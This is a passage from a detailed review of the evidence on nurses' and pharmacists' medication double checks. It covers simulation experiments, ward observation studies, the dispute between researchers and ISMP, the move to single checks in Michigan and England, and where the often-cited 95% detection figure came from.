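The results of all these studies are hard to carry over to a ward, because the nurses met errors much more often than they would in ordinary work. In the 2026 trial they had 640 chances to detect an error in 1,160 doses, or about 55 for every 100 doses. Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol*, cite error rates of about 5.6% for doses given by mouth and 35% for doses given into a vein. Some ward studies count more errors because their observers include every departure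 from an order or a written instruction, many of them minor. The planted errors were mistakes that a nurse was meant to find and act on, and mistakes of that kind are much less common on a ward.

The detection rates in these trials are probably higher than the rates on a ward. A nurse who finds an error in every second dose has good reason to keep looking, but one who has checked hundreds of correct doses since the last error may stop reading closely. Participants in a simulation also know that someone is studying them, even if they don't know what the errors are.

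The comparison between one checker and two is more trustworthy than either rate alone, because the artificial conditions affect both. It could still differ in practice. A two-hour session can't show whether loafing gets worse as trust builds over a year of checking the same colleague's work and finding nothing wrong. It also can't show the effects of fetching a second nurse from another patient. In the laboratory the partner was already in the room, so the extra 4.96 minutes probably leaves out some of the time a double check takes in practice.

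Simulations also cannot measure harm. A missed error counts the same in the detection rate whether it would have made a patient slightly drowsy or stopped the patient's breathing. A modest rise in detection could prevent a large share of the injuries if second checkers are better at catching gross errors than small ones, or very few if they are worse at it, and the overall percentage can't show which is true.

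Fylan and colleagues plan to test single checking on hospital wards. Over 12 months, in six clinical services at three English hospital trusts, they will make a single check the default for medicines that now need two signatures. Observers will record how staff give medicines before and after the change. Newly qualified and temporary nurses can use a "supported single check", in which the nurse prepares and checks the medicine alone but asks a colleague about one point, such as a difficult calculation.

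That arrangement fits the 2026 results fairly well. The newer nurses did best when the check was theirs alone, and a question about one calculation leaves the responsibility with the person asking. But asking a colleague also brings back some of the priming that independent checks are meant to avoid, because the colleague hears the first nurse's view of the problem. The study has no randomised comparison and is mainly meant to test whether wards can make the change and whether researchers can measure its results. Fylan and colleagues intend to use the findings to design a randomised trial.

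## Experiments outside medicine

The 2026 trial with nurses couldn't isolate the effect of independence or show how hard each nurse looked for errors. Researchers in other fields have studied both questions, mostly with volunteers doing simulated work at a computer.

### Checking apart or together

*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods directly. Westbrook, who led the nurse trial, was part of the research team. The 198 participants worked in pairs through a 32-minute simulation, and their main task was to spot trains on the wrong route. They identified these trains more accurately when checking independently than when checking collaboratively. The abstract doesn't give the size of the difference.

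Some tasks required matching, which resembles what Pfeiffer and colleagues call comparison. Others required "critical analysis and assimilation", which is closer to judging whether an order makes sense. Participants were more accurate at matching. This fits the Toronto experiment, in which nurses caught most wrong-patient errors with a good checklist but none of the orders that were unsuitable for the patient. The rail researchers found no link between interruptions and accuracy, although half an hour of simulated work is a weak test of their effect on a ward.

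Everyone in the rail experiment had a partner, so it can't show whether either kind of pair does better than one person. In the nurse trial, independent pairs did do better than one person. The tasks and people were too different to combine the two results into one estimate. But together, the two results make it more likely that some of the nurses' gain came from independence and the rest from having a second person check at all.

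### Two people monitoring one system

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have measured effort as well as errors. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) gave 36 people, nearly all students, three jobs in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did sums to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change coolant, and monitored an automated system that controlled the reaction chambers. The system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. To verify this, participants had to click two buttons that revealed the raw readings. Anyone who did nothing for five seconds lost the chance to check.

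Some participants did all three jobs alone. The researchers told the others that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's joint result would count. A partition separated the desks, and the partners were not allowed to talk.

Out of 144 chances to check the system, people working alone made an average of 112 full checks and people who shared the job made 85, about a quarter fewer. At least one member of each pair checked on 125 occasions, not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and independently of each other, at least one would have checked on about 137 occasions. The pairs' lead was clearest in the first eight minutes and then almost vanished, because people working alone began to check more often while those with a partner checked slightly less.

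Neither partner could see or hear what the other had found, so priming can't explain the drop. Keeping checkers from knowing each other's findings does not stop them from relying on each other. But the automated system never failed during the experiment, so the researchers could count checks but not missed errors.

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested whether expecting individual feedback helps people who share a monitoring job miss fewer failures. In two experiments, some people monitored an automated system alone and others shared the job with a partner. Some of those with partners expected the researchers to judge only the team's performance, and others expected individual feedback afterwards. People who expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. Those who expected individual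 feedback checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) had already found, with 46 people, that sharing the job reduced checking, and that expecting individual feedback made the reduction smaller.

Expecting feedback was enough to improve people's monitoring, since the feedback was due only after the experiment and couldn't have taught them to monitor better while they worked. A hospital that wanted the same effect would need to record what each nurse found before the two compared results.

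### Inspecting one after the other

The partners in the chemical plant worked at the same time, but a second nurse usually checks after the first has finished. *Sequential human redundancy* (Cymek and Manzey, 2022) reports two experiments on checks done in sequence, and Cymek (2024) summarises them in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy*. Participants inspected the quality of chemical products while doing two other tasks. In the blinded experiment, the second inspector did not see the first one's verdicts, and neither inspector put in less effort than people working alone.

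In the nonblinded experiment, second inspectors received verdicts from a partner who was almost always right. They verified far fewer products than people working alone and missed more defects. They didn't spend the time they saved on the task that only they were responsible for. First inspectors, who knew that a colleague would see their verdicts, kept up their effort. In both experiments, two people together still checked more products and found more defects than one person.

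Cymek then repeated the comparison without the extra tasks. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble breast X-rays, for a letter E hidden among visual noise and similar-looking Fs. Only one image in ten contained a target. Moving the mouse sharpened a small part of the image, which let Cymek record where people looked and for how long. In the blinded experiment, second inspectors started from unmarked images. In the nonblinded one, they saw scripted marks presented as a partner's. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, then stopped, which left nine targets for the second inspector to find unaided.

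The table shows the average number of targets found out of nine. The blinded figures are averages over the whole session, and the nonblinded figures cover only the last quarter.

| Who inspected | Blinded | Nonblinded |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 3.58 | 3.21 |
| First inspector | 4.47 | 4.00 |
| Second inspector | 4.10 | 3.05 |
| Both inspectors combined | 6.38 | 6.06 |

The differences between individual inspectors were small enough to be due to chance, but pairs did much better than one person. In the blinded experiment, pairs found 71% of targets. Two inspectors working independently, each doing as well as people working alone, would have found about 64%. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 per session compared with 1.6 for one person.

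When second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, they spent 7.0 seconds on each image, significantly less than the 8.9 seconds first inspectors spent. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds. First inspectors may have taken more care because they expected a colleague to see their marks, though the difference between them and people working alone fell just short of significance. Showing the marks hardly changed the pairs' combined results. Over the last quarter of the session, pairs found 70% of targets in the blinded experiment and 67% in the nonblinded one.

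This seems to conflict with the rail experiment, where keeping partners independent improved accuracy. But Cymek tested blinded and nonblinded inspection in separate experiments and did not randomise people between them. The pairs were also artificial. Cymek combined the results of people whose computers were not connected, so no second inspector saw the marks of the person they were paired with. Real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets, and a second inspector who noticed so many gaps might have searched harder.

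A more serious limitation for medicine is that the scripted marks were sometimes missing but never wrong. The experiment could show whether people stop searching when a partner seems reliable, but not whether they accept a false answer, which is the risk when a nurse hears "5 units" but the doctor ordered something else.

How reliable the first person appears seems to affect how well the second person checks. Cymek describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people looked for errors in a document. When a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors. This did not happen after a less reliable reviewer. In another study, second inspectors searched ultrasound images of a copper part for cracks and other flaws after a colleague who had found only 66% of them. Some had been told that this colleague was highly experienced,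 but they found as many flaws as those who had not. Seeing a partner's mistakes apparently mattered more than the partner's reputation. Over years on a well-run ward, a second nurse sees mostly correct work, as did the readers in the 1997 experiment who put in less effort.

Time and clicks can also fail to show a loss of attention. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others believed they were double-checking a robot arm that had already marked the defects. The marks were complete until the last quarter of the session, when the robot missed five defects. People who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, while people working alone found 4.2.

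Both groups had searched for about the same time and uncovered about the same amount of each board. The researchers suggest that people following the robot looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw. The estimate is rough, with only five defects per person, but it is a reason not to judge a check by how long it took or what the checker opened.

### Do two people find more than one?

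McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed the evidence from high-risk industries other than healthcare. Although industries have used double checks for decades, a search of six databases found only nine quantitative studies, most of fair quality. Two were about aviation, three were about chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology studies of proofreading and visual search. None found that two people detected errors better than one.

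The review is good evidence that nobody had shown a benefit, but weaker evidence that there is none, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. In the 2016 chemical plant experiment, pairs made 11% more checks than one person, but 36 participants were too few to tell whether this was due to chance. The review's result also fits poorly with Cymek's 2018 experiments, in which pairs did better than one person once they expected individual feedback. The 2024 inspection experiments found a much larger advantage.

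The studies may disagree partly because the first person left more to find in some than in others. A lone inspector in the image search missed about 60% of targets, so even a mediocre second inspector could find many more. A lone worker in the chemical plant already checked the system on 78% of occasions, so a partner had less room to help. Cymek therefore recommends a second inspector mainly where individuals fall well short of the required performance, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and where people have no competing tasks.

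It is harder to explain why sharing reduced effort in the chemical plant but not in the blinded inspections. Competing tasks can't be the whole reason, because participants in the 2022 experiments had them too. Partners in the plant worked at the same time and had little reason to think that checking the system would be useful. Either difference could matter, and none of these experiments varied one while holding the other constant.

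The nurse trial's results also differ somewhat from the inspection results. Its first checkers found fewer errors than nurses working alone, while first inspectors in Berlin showed no such loss. The nurses worked beside a colleague, but the Berlin inspectors didn't know their partners and never interacted with them. People may rely more easily on someone they know, but these studies didn't test that.

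### Doing the work again or reading it over

Reconstruction and confirm-only verification are easier to compare when the task is copying figures from paper into a computer, because the right answer is on the page. Visual checking means comparing the typed figures with the paper by eye, while double entry means typing all the figures again and having the computer flag any differences.

In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to visual checking, double entry or a single entry with no check. Each student entered 30 sheets of data. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no check. Because of the remaining errors, two-thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently the items in a questionnaire agree. Some values were off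 by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019), Barchard, Freeman and colleagues later planted errors in 20 sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Double entry was again much more accurate than the other methods, but slower. People who read the data aloud were often substantially more accurate alone than with a partner. As in the rail experiment, working together seems to have been a poor way to use two people.

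A second person may not be necessary. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* examines records from four trials of a drug for intestinal worms. It cites evidence that double entry remains the better method whether one person types the data twice or two people type it once each. This supports Pfeiffer and colleagues' view that a double check depends on what people do with the information, not on how many people do it.

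These experiments probably overstate the benefit of reworking alone, because in double entry a person reads the source again and a computer compares the results. The pharmacist who calculated 0.068 and then misread 0.68 on the screen had done the reworking but had no computer to compare the figures. A hospital that asked nurses to recalculate a dose and compare the results by eye would be adopting only part of the method that worked.

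People can also make mistakes after the computer has flagged a mismatch. Barchard and colleagues advise them to make each entry match the original sheet, not the other entry, and suggest that a new person might correct the mismatches. Some clinical researchers already use a new person for this. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* defines double entry as two people entering data independently and a third resolving any differences.

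Double checks have helped less when the work requires interpretation. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (2025), 100 participants took figures on side effects from published medical trials, as researchers do when they combine results from many studies. After a cross-check, the error rate, measured by study, fell from 65% to 45% for drug trials and from 60% to 40% for trials of other treatments. That is a reduction of about a third, much smaller than the reduction from double entry in the typing experiments. However, the experiment compared error rates before and after the cross-check and had no separate group that went without one.

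One likely reason is that a person extracting data has to find the right figure in a report and decide what it means, while a typist only has to copy it. The researchers suggest that a third extraction might reduce errors further, though it would probably help more with slips than with passages that every reader misreads.

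## Observation on hospital wards

Nurses in a simulation carry out the procedure that researchers ask for, but on a ward the hospital writes the procedure and a busy nurse decides how much of it to follow. Researchers can find out what ward nurses do by standing beside them, recording each dose and later comparing it with the patient's chart.

### A detailed policy that nurses half followed

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and Raban followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The hospital required an independent double check for most medicines and left it optional for lower-risk ones such as vitamins, skin creams and inhalers. The second nurse had to verify, among other things, the order, the dose for the child's weight, the calculation and the prepared medicine. The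 policy set out each step, with a flow chart, and stressed that the check should be independent.

Seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications shadowed nurses on nine wards over 22 weeks in 2016. They recorded what the nurses gave and how they checked it, but did not see the patients' charts. Later, a reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the records with the charts. The reviewer counted every departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. Because the two jobs were separate, knowing that a dose was wrong could not affect how anyone judged the check.

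The observers called a check independent only if the nurses completed every observable step and shared no information during any of them. If one nurse gave the other details at any step, the check was primed. If the nurses left out a step, the check was incomplete, and the team treated it as no double check. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, 36 (1.0%) had an independent one and 3,296 (92.5%) had a primed one. The other 231 (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none.

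Nurses nearly always followed the rule to fetch a second person, but almost never the rule that the second check be independent. "Primed" covers both a nurse who heard the drug's name and then recalculated the dose from the child's weight and one who glanced at a syringe and agreed. Westbrook and colleagues could not test whether the amount of priming made a difference. The 1% is a good measure of how often nurses followed the whole policy, but it leaves out primed nurses who still redid some of the work.

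Vague instructions are an unlikely explanation in Sydney, though the team concedes that some nurses may not have read the policy. Vague instructions may matter more in England. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts and found that 63% asked for an independent check, but only 26% gave any detail on how to do a double check or why independence matters.

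### Errors with and without a second nurse

The table shows the Sydney reviewer's findings. The study didn't measure injuries, so "potential harm" is the reviewer's rating of the harm an error could have caused.

| | Check required, double check done | Check required, incomplete or not done | Check optional, double check done | Check optional, single check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3,332 | 231 | 416 | 1,161 |
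| Errors per 100 doses | 72 | 71 | 29 | 37 |
| Doses with at least one error | 40.5% | 42.4% | 26.2% | 33.7% |
| Doses with moderate or serious potential harm | 11.3% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 6.6% |

The team then adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, including experience, interruptions and how the child received the drug, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an error are the number of doses with an error divided by the number without. A ratio below 1 means the odds were lower when a second nurse checked.

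Where the hospital required a double check, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21) for any error and 0.86 (0.65 to 1.15) for potential severity, and neither was statistically significant. Where the check was optional, the odds ratio was 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) for any error and 0.75 (0.57 to 0.99) for potential severity, and both were significant.

Westbrook's team concluded that the primed checks gave patients no additional protection, which is a little stronger than the figures support. The confidence interval for required checks includes both a one-third reduction in the odds of an error and a one-fifth increase. The interval is wide because nurses complied so well that only 231 doses were left for comparison, and a second nurse had partly checked some of those. Nurses also didn't skip checks at random. If they mostly skipped them for doses they found easy, the two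 groups could have similar error rates even if the checks prevented errors.

The study observed too few independent checks to show whether independence helps. About 40% of the doses with a required check contained an error, so about 15 of the 36 independently checked doses would contain one if independence made no difference. If independence prevented a quarter of those errors, about 11 would remain. With 11 errors in 36 doses, the true error rate could be anywhere from below 20% to above 45%, a range that includes the rate for primed checks. The few nurses who followed the policy exactly may also have been more careful in other ways. The team therefore combined the independent checks with the primed ones, so the results almost entirely describe primed checking.

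### When nurses chose to ask

A second check was optional for 1,577 doses. Nurses asked for one on 416 of them, and only seven of those checks were independent. So independence can't explain why the optional checks were associated with fewer errors.

Choosing to ask for a check may itself explain the benefit. A nurse who asks for help because a dose looks odd gives the colleague a specific question to answer, which a routine check seldom does. Westbrook's team favours this kind of explanation. Nurses in their first two years were the most likely to ask, which suggests they asked when they felt unsure. Most of the benefit came from fewer dose errors, with 17.3 per 100 doses when there was a second check and 29.0 when there was not.

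But nurses who ask for a check may be more careful or have more time. They were more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking. The analysis adjusted for this, but observers can't record how conscientious a nurse is. On the other hand, if nurses asked mainly about difficult doses, the checks prevented more errors than the odds ratio suggests.

The difference between required and optional checks may not be real, either. One result was significant and the other was not, but the gap between 0.71 and 0.89 could be due to chance, given the two confidence intervals. The finding is a reason to test a policy that lets nurses decide when to ask for a check, but it is too weak by itself to justify adopting one.

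The checks took a lot of time. In a sample of 803 doses, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, or 7.9 minutes if the drug went into a vein. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, so the team estimated that required checks took about 133 hours of nurses' time daily and cost about A$7,344 a day, or A$2.7 million a year. The estimate leaves out the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague.

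### Nurses rarely both worked out the dose

A double check has many steps, and an overall compliance rate may not show which ones nurses skip. For *Medication errors in children* (2013), Alsulami watched nurses give 2,000 doses to 876 patients over four months in 2012 at Derbyshire Children's Hospital in England, which required two nurses to check every medicine. Alsulami noted whether both nurses did each of 11 steps, plus four more for intravenous drugs. The study also appeared as a journal article in 2014.

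Both nurses did 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time. They checked the drug for 98% of doses, the measured amount for 99% and the patient's identity for 96%. They were less consistent about going to the bedside together (83%), checking the speed of an injection into a vein (71%) and labelling the syringes of salt water used to flush the line (67%). Calculating the dose was by far the least consistent step, at 30%.

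For most steps, both nurses only had to look at the same thing, but for the calculation, each had to work out the dose separately before they compared answers. This was the only step defined as reconstruction, and nurses left it out most often. The 30% may be somewhat too low, because an observer can't see mental arithmetic, though Alsulami wrote only that separate calculation was often not obvious.

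In Derbyshire, both nurses calculated the dose for 48% of weekend doses but only 25% of weekday doses. Alsulami suggests that nurses had fewer interruptions at weekends. In Sydney, too, the odds that nurses would do a required double check were 50% higher at weekends. But in Derbyshire, both nurses were present when the patient received the medicine for only 68% of weekend doses, compared with 87% of weekday doses.

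Alsulami found 191 errors, or 9.6 per 100 doses. In a third of these, a nurse left a parent to give the medicine unobserved. The much higher rate in Sydney partly reflects different counting rules, so it doesn't show that the Sydney nurses were less careful. Since every medicine in Derbyshire needed a double check, the study there couldn't compare double checks with single checks.

None of the 191 errors was a wrong dose, even though nurses rarely calculated doses separately. This is weak evidence that the calculations were unnecessary, because Alsulami defined an error as a departure from the prescription or from hospital policy. Recalculating a dose from the child's weight can expose a mistake in the prescription itself, and a study that uses the prescription as its standard will tend to miss that benefit. The Sydney study also compared doses with the prescriber's order, so it has much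 the same limitation.

### The dispute over 13 studies

Researchers and safety organisations disputed the evidence before the Sydney results came out. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies published up to October 2018 and rated only three as good. Six of the 13 measured how often nurses did the checks but not whether the checks reduced errors. None measured harm to patients. The review, which Westbrook co-wrote, found insufficient evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors than single checks.

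The largest of the 13 studies was a 1992 Australian trial covering 129,234 doses on three wards for older patients. Two of the wards switched between single and double checks. There were 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, so it took about 1,160 double checks to prevent one error. The researchers counted errors from charts and incident reports, which miss most of the errors an observer would see. In the Sydney study, the error rate was more than 100 times as high even for single-checked doses of lower-risk medicines, though the two studies defined errors differently.

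A trial of 5,238 insulin injections had a worse problem, because nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records for errors by nurses who single-checked. This would have made double checks look better even if they prevented no errors. The odds of an error were initially 28% lower with double checks, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for some nurses giving many of the injections.

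The best evidence for double checks on real wards came from Finland, where observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses to adults. The odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked. This was an observational study, so the nurses or doses may have differed in ways the analysis did not account for. It is also unclear what the double checks involved. Koyama and colleagues counted the study among those that described the checks as independent, but Westbrook's team later wrote that the study had not defined double-checking.

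ISMP responded in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019). It agreed that most of the studies were weak, but argued that hospitals shouldn't give up double checks for that reason. Studies that only record whether nurses comply can't show whether a proper check works, and most of the 13 didn't separate independent checks from primed ones. Very few tested double checks limited to a short list of dangerous medicines, as ISMP recommends. ISMP added that all seven studies that compared errors had found fewer with double checks.

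That last claim is too strong. Westbrook's team classified three of the seven as showing no effect. In a study of 12 rural US hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient when nurses double-checked, compared with 16 of 23 when they single-checked. An Australian hospital recorded four errors in seven months of double checks and five in seven months of single checks. Neither study is large enough to show whether double checks help.

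The two sides also disagreed about harm. Koyama and colleagues pointed out that only about 1% to 4% of errors in giving medicines injure anyone, so even a large fall in errors might prevent few injuries. ISMP replied that this average is misleading for the medicines it has in mind, which are much more likely to cause catastrophic harm when someone makes a mistake. ISMP's argument is stronger here, but it is only about where checks would be most useful if they worked.

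In 2021, Westbrook's team wrote that neither the review nor their own results supported ISMP's statement that there was enough evidence to call independent double checks worth the effort if hospitals used them judiciously. They also doubted that more training would help, because large-scale independent checking might not be practical on a busy ward. They called for a randomised trial at several hospitals.

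Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. A hospital manager needs to know what happens when nurses are told to do independent checks, and in Sydney they did primed checks instead. ISMP defends independent checks done as specified, which the ward studies hardly tested. The 2026 simulation trial did test them and found a modest benefit, but only among experienced nurses.

### ISMP's case for fewer checks

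ISMP advises hospitals to rely first on stronger measures, such as barcode scanning, standard procedures and computer alerts that block an unsafe order, and then to add a few independent double checks where a mistake would be most dangerous. It does not recommend a double check for every child or even for every high-risk medicine. Nurses with fewer checks to do should have time to do them properly. ISMP also wants the second person to judge, separately from the first, whether the drug suits the patient's diagnosis and whether the dose is appropriate.

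The argument about time is plausible, and the Sydney study doesn't refute it. That hospital required checks for 69% of the doses observed, so the results can't show how nurses would behave if it required them for only 5%. But shortening the list may not be enough. When a children's hospital in Michigan shortened its list, the nurses approved, but the error rate didn't change appreciably.

### A unit that stopped requiring double checks

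The Michigan hospital eventually dropped the double-check requirement in its 24-bed intensive care unit for children. In *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) examined 37,968 doses of high-risk medicines given to 4,417 patients there over 40 months, before and after the change.

*Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) explains how the unit reached that decision. The hospital had run at least four projects in five years to get nurses to follow the double-check policy. After another error in 2019, it asked a specialist in how people interact with their work environment to lead an investigation. The investigators intended to strengthen the check but came to doubt that it was a good idea.

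One problem was that when a nurse scanned a medicine on the list, the electronic record locked the computer until a second nurse signed. Finding that nurse took 2 to 32 minutes, and 7.5 on average. Meanwhile, the patient waited for the drug and the first nurse couldn't use the computer for anything else. Under the new policy, nurses checked alone and looked for a colleague only if they had a question.

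In the first year, the rate of errors involving these medicines fell from 1.21% to 0.78%. Over the full 40 months, however, double and single checks did not differ significantly in deaths, length of stay or the rate of reported errors. The early fall is therefore poor evidence that single checks are safer. Single checks took an average of 1.94 minutes, compared with 9.7 minutes for double checks. By the end, 94% of nurses preferred single checks, up from 59%.

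The study's main weakness is that it counted errors that staff reported. A second nurse who spots a mistake may also report it, so without that nurse, the unit could have had more errors but the same number of reports. Deaths and length of stay are unlikely to show whether errors increased, since they depend mostly on how ill the children are.

It was also a before-and-after study with no comparison unit, so anything else that changed over those years could have affected the results. The people who designed the change also evaluated it, and they had argued for it in a staff briefing beforehand. Support for single checks rose from 58% to 91% after the briefing. The pilot excluded chemotherapy, intravenous nutrition and heart patients in intensive care, so the results don't cover some of the treatments for which the case for a second check is strongest.

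Konwinski and colleagues describe the old procedure as an independent double check, but they had no observers recording how nurses carried it out. Four projects to improve compliance suggest that nurses often did not follow it, so their study is better evidence about removing a compulsory second signature than about removing independent checks.

The unit's technology may also explain why the second nurse added so little. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don’t Do It Again* (2024) points out that barcode scanners now do much of the matching that a second nurse used to do, and that computers probably do most of the calculations. A hospital without these tools might lose more by dropping the check. Both tools rely on what people enter. The article describes a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10. The scanner confirmed the patient, the drug and the dose because all three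 matched the order. The nurse realised the dose was wrong for that patient only after giving it, and then treated the resulting low blood sugar.

### Getting nurses to comply

A hospital that keeps requiring double checks has to get nurses to do them. Zhao and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2024 and found ten on what affects compliance but only four on ways to improve it. Nurses were less likely to double-check when they were short of time, when colleagues interrupted them or were unavailable, when the medicine room was crowded, or when they thought the risk was low.

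The four studies of improvements tried training, reminders, feedback and audits based on barcode records. Compliance generally rose, but Zhao and colleagues describe the evaluations as limited and inconsistent. In one, at a US children's hospital, staff introduced a second check of infusion pumps for patients having scans. They used training, visual reminders and a change to the electronic record, and recorded errors fell from four a month to one. However, staff themselves reported both the checks and the errors, and the numbers are very small.

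Better compliance may only lead to more primed checks like those in Sydney. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double checks only in higher-risk situations and redesigning the work so that nurses have the time, space and staff to check independently. ISMP takes a similar position, but nobody has yet shown on a ward that this approach reduces errors.

### England's test of single checks

Fylan and colleagues are running a study in England, called SAM-I, that removes routine double checks. According to the University of Hertfordshire, NHS England made whether double checks reduce errors a national research priority in 2022. Estimates of what the checks cost the health service range from £412 million to £1.28 billion a year.

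SAM-I changes several things along with the policy. The electronic record no longer requires a second signature. Nurses learn how to do a careful single check, and a poster in the medicine room lists the steps. Nurses also get reference guides, a colleague on the ward who promotes the change, and a promise from managers not to blame them if something goes wrong. If errors fall, the study won't be able to show which of these changes was responsible. Cancer wards are not taking part.

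In a supported single check, a newly qualified or temporary nurse asks a colleague about one point. This resembles the optional checks in Sydney, where the least experienced nurses were the most likely to ask. The discussion could be more useful if the colleague worked out the answer from the chart before hearing the nurse's figure, but Fylan and colleagues don't include that in their definition.

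The study has no results yet. ISRCTN (2026), a registry of clinical studies, lists 1 September 2026 as the first enrolment date and April 2028 as the completion date. Observers will compare what they see with the patients' records, which should measure errors better than the staff reports used in Michigan.

Even so, SAM-I won't be large enough to show whether single checks are as safe as double checks. Fylan and colleagues expect to observe about 30 doses of the affected medicines per ward before the change and 30 after, or about 180 at each stage. If a fifth of those doses contained an error, chance alone could shift the difference between the stages by about eight percentage points in either direction. The researchers don't plan to test the difference statistically.

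Halligan, Baxter and colleagues describe a trial that would follow, in which some groups of staff and patients switch to single checks first while others wait and serve as the comparison. The researchers intend to test whether single checks are worse than double checks by more than a fixed margin. They still have to decide how many extra errors, if any, would be acceptable in return for the time saved.

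## Checking in pharmacies

A nurse who wants a second check usually calls a colleague over and stays while the colleague looks. In a hospital pharmacy, a technician often prepares the medicine and leaves it for a pharmacist to check later. *Statistical process control within the Six Sigma DMAIC framework* cites a survey of 21 hospitals in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, in which about three-quarters worked this way. Being apart gives the technician less opportunity to tell the pharmacist what to expect, but the pharmacist hasn't watched the work and has to rely on the evidence the technician leaves.

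According to *Double-Checking*, pharmacists in 2003 usually checked orders technicians typed into the computer, but colleagues did not usually check orders pharmacists typed. Some hospitals had only one pharmacist on duty at night or at weekends, so medicines could leave the pharmacy without a second check.

### Where the 95% comes from

The claim that a double check finds 95% of errors goes back at least to an ISMP bulletin of March 2003, which *Double-Checking* reprints. One of the bulletin's two sources was a 1998 article by Campbell and Facchinetti on monitoring dispensing and checking errors with control charts, which plot an error rate over time to show unusual changes. The other was a 2001 technical report by University of Cincinnati psychologist Anthony Grasha and colleagues. According to ISMP, Grasha's team planted errors in sample pharmacy orders and in medication carts, which hold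 the doses for a ward, and measured how many an independent check found.

Later summaries differ on what the 95% measured. In Pharmacy Times, *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* gives a range of 93% to 97% for independent checks of planted errors. *Mental Errors in the Pharmacy* (2002), also in Pharmacy Times, attributes the figure to pharmacists checking their own work, with each further check finding 95% of the errors the previous one missed. That is hard to reconcile with another of Grasha's results, that people in a pharmacy simulation were significantly better at finding other people's mistakes than their own. Self-checking also reduced errors by only 21% overall, but the pharmacists checked themselves only periodically, so much of their work may have had no extra check.

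The description of the arithmetic attached to the figure also changed. In 2003, the bulletin illustrated how double checks help by multiplying a dispensing error rate of 5% by a 5% chance that the checker misses an error, which gives 0.25%. By 2019, a table published by ISMP listed the fall from 5% to 0.25% under Campbell and Facchinetti's study, as something the double check had achieved. The study may have observed exactly that fall, but it seems more likely that an example came to be treated as a finding as people repeated it. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) repeats the calculation as an error rate of 1 in 400. The same article says the literature suggests that double checks reduce medication errors by about 30%, far less than the 95% reduction in the calculation.

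There are good reasons not to expect bedside checks to catch 95% of errors, even if that figure is right for planted errors in a pharmacy. Someone checking a cart can mostly compare the drawer with the order, which names the drug and strength that should be there. A nurse may also have to check a calculation or a pump setting, or judge whether the order suits the patient, and the Toronto nurses caught none of the unsuitable orders. The second nurse on a ward has also usually heard the first nurse's answer already. So 95% seems closer to an upper limit for careful matching than to a forecast for ordinary double checks.

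The pharmacy studies also don't settle how long such performance lasts. ISMP reports that neither workload nor time on shift affected error detection in Grasha's planted-error study. But according to the 2002 Pharmacy Times article, pharmacists who monitored their own work found fewer mistakes the longer they had worked continuously on one activity. Both could be true, since someone six hours into a shift may have just changed tasks. The article recommends taking a short break or doing a different task before checking.

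### Errors that survive the check

Grasha's team also looked at real prescriptions. Community pharmacists randomly checked 5,700 prescriptions awaiting collection and found errors in 4.2% of them. About half of these errors could have mattered clinically. In a second study, pharmacists compared 15,600 completed prescription forms with their computer labels and found discrepancies in 2.6%.

Pharmacy Times treats these results as support for double checks, because pharmacists making random checks found errors that would otherwise have reached customers. The results are also evidence about the pharmacies' existing checks. If those checks had caught 95% of errors, about 84% of prescriptions (4.2 ÷ 0.05) would have to have been wrong beforehand for 4.2% to be wrong afterwards, which is not believable. Either the existing checks caught far fewer errors, or many prescriptions had no real second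 check, perhaps because only one pharmacist was on duty. The true share of faulty prescriptions may also have been above 4.2%, since the random checks could miss errors too.

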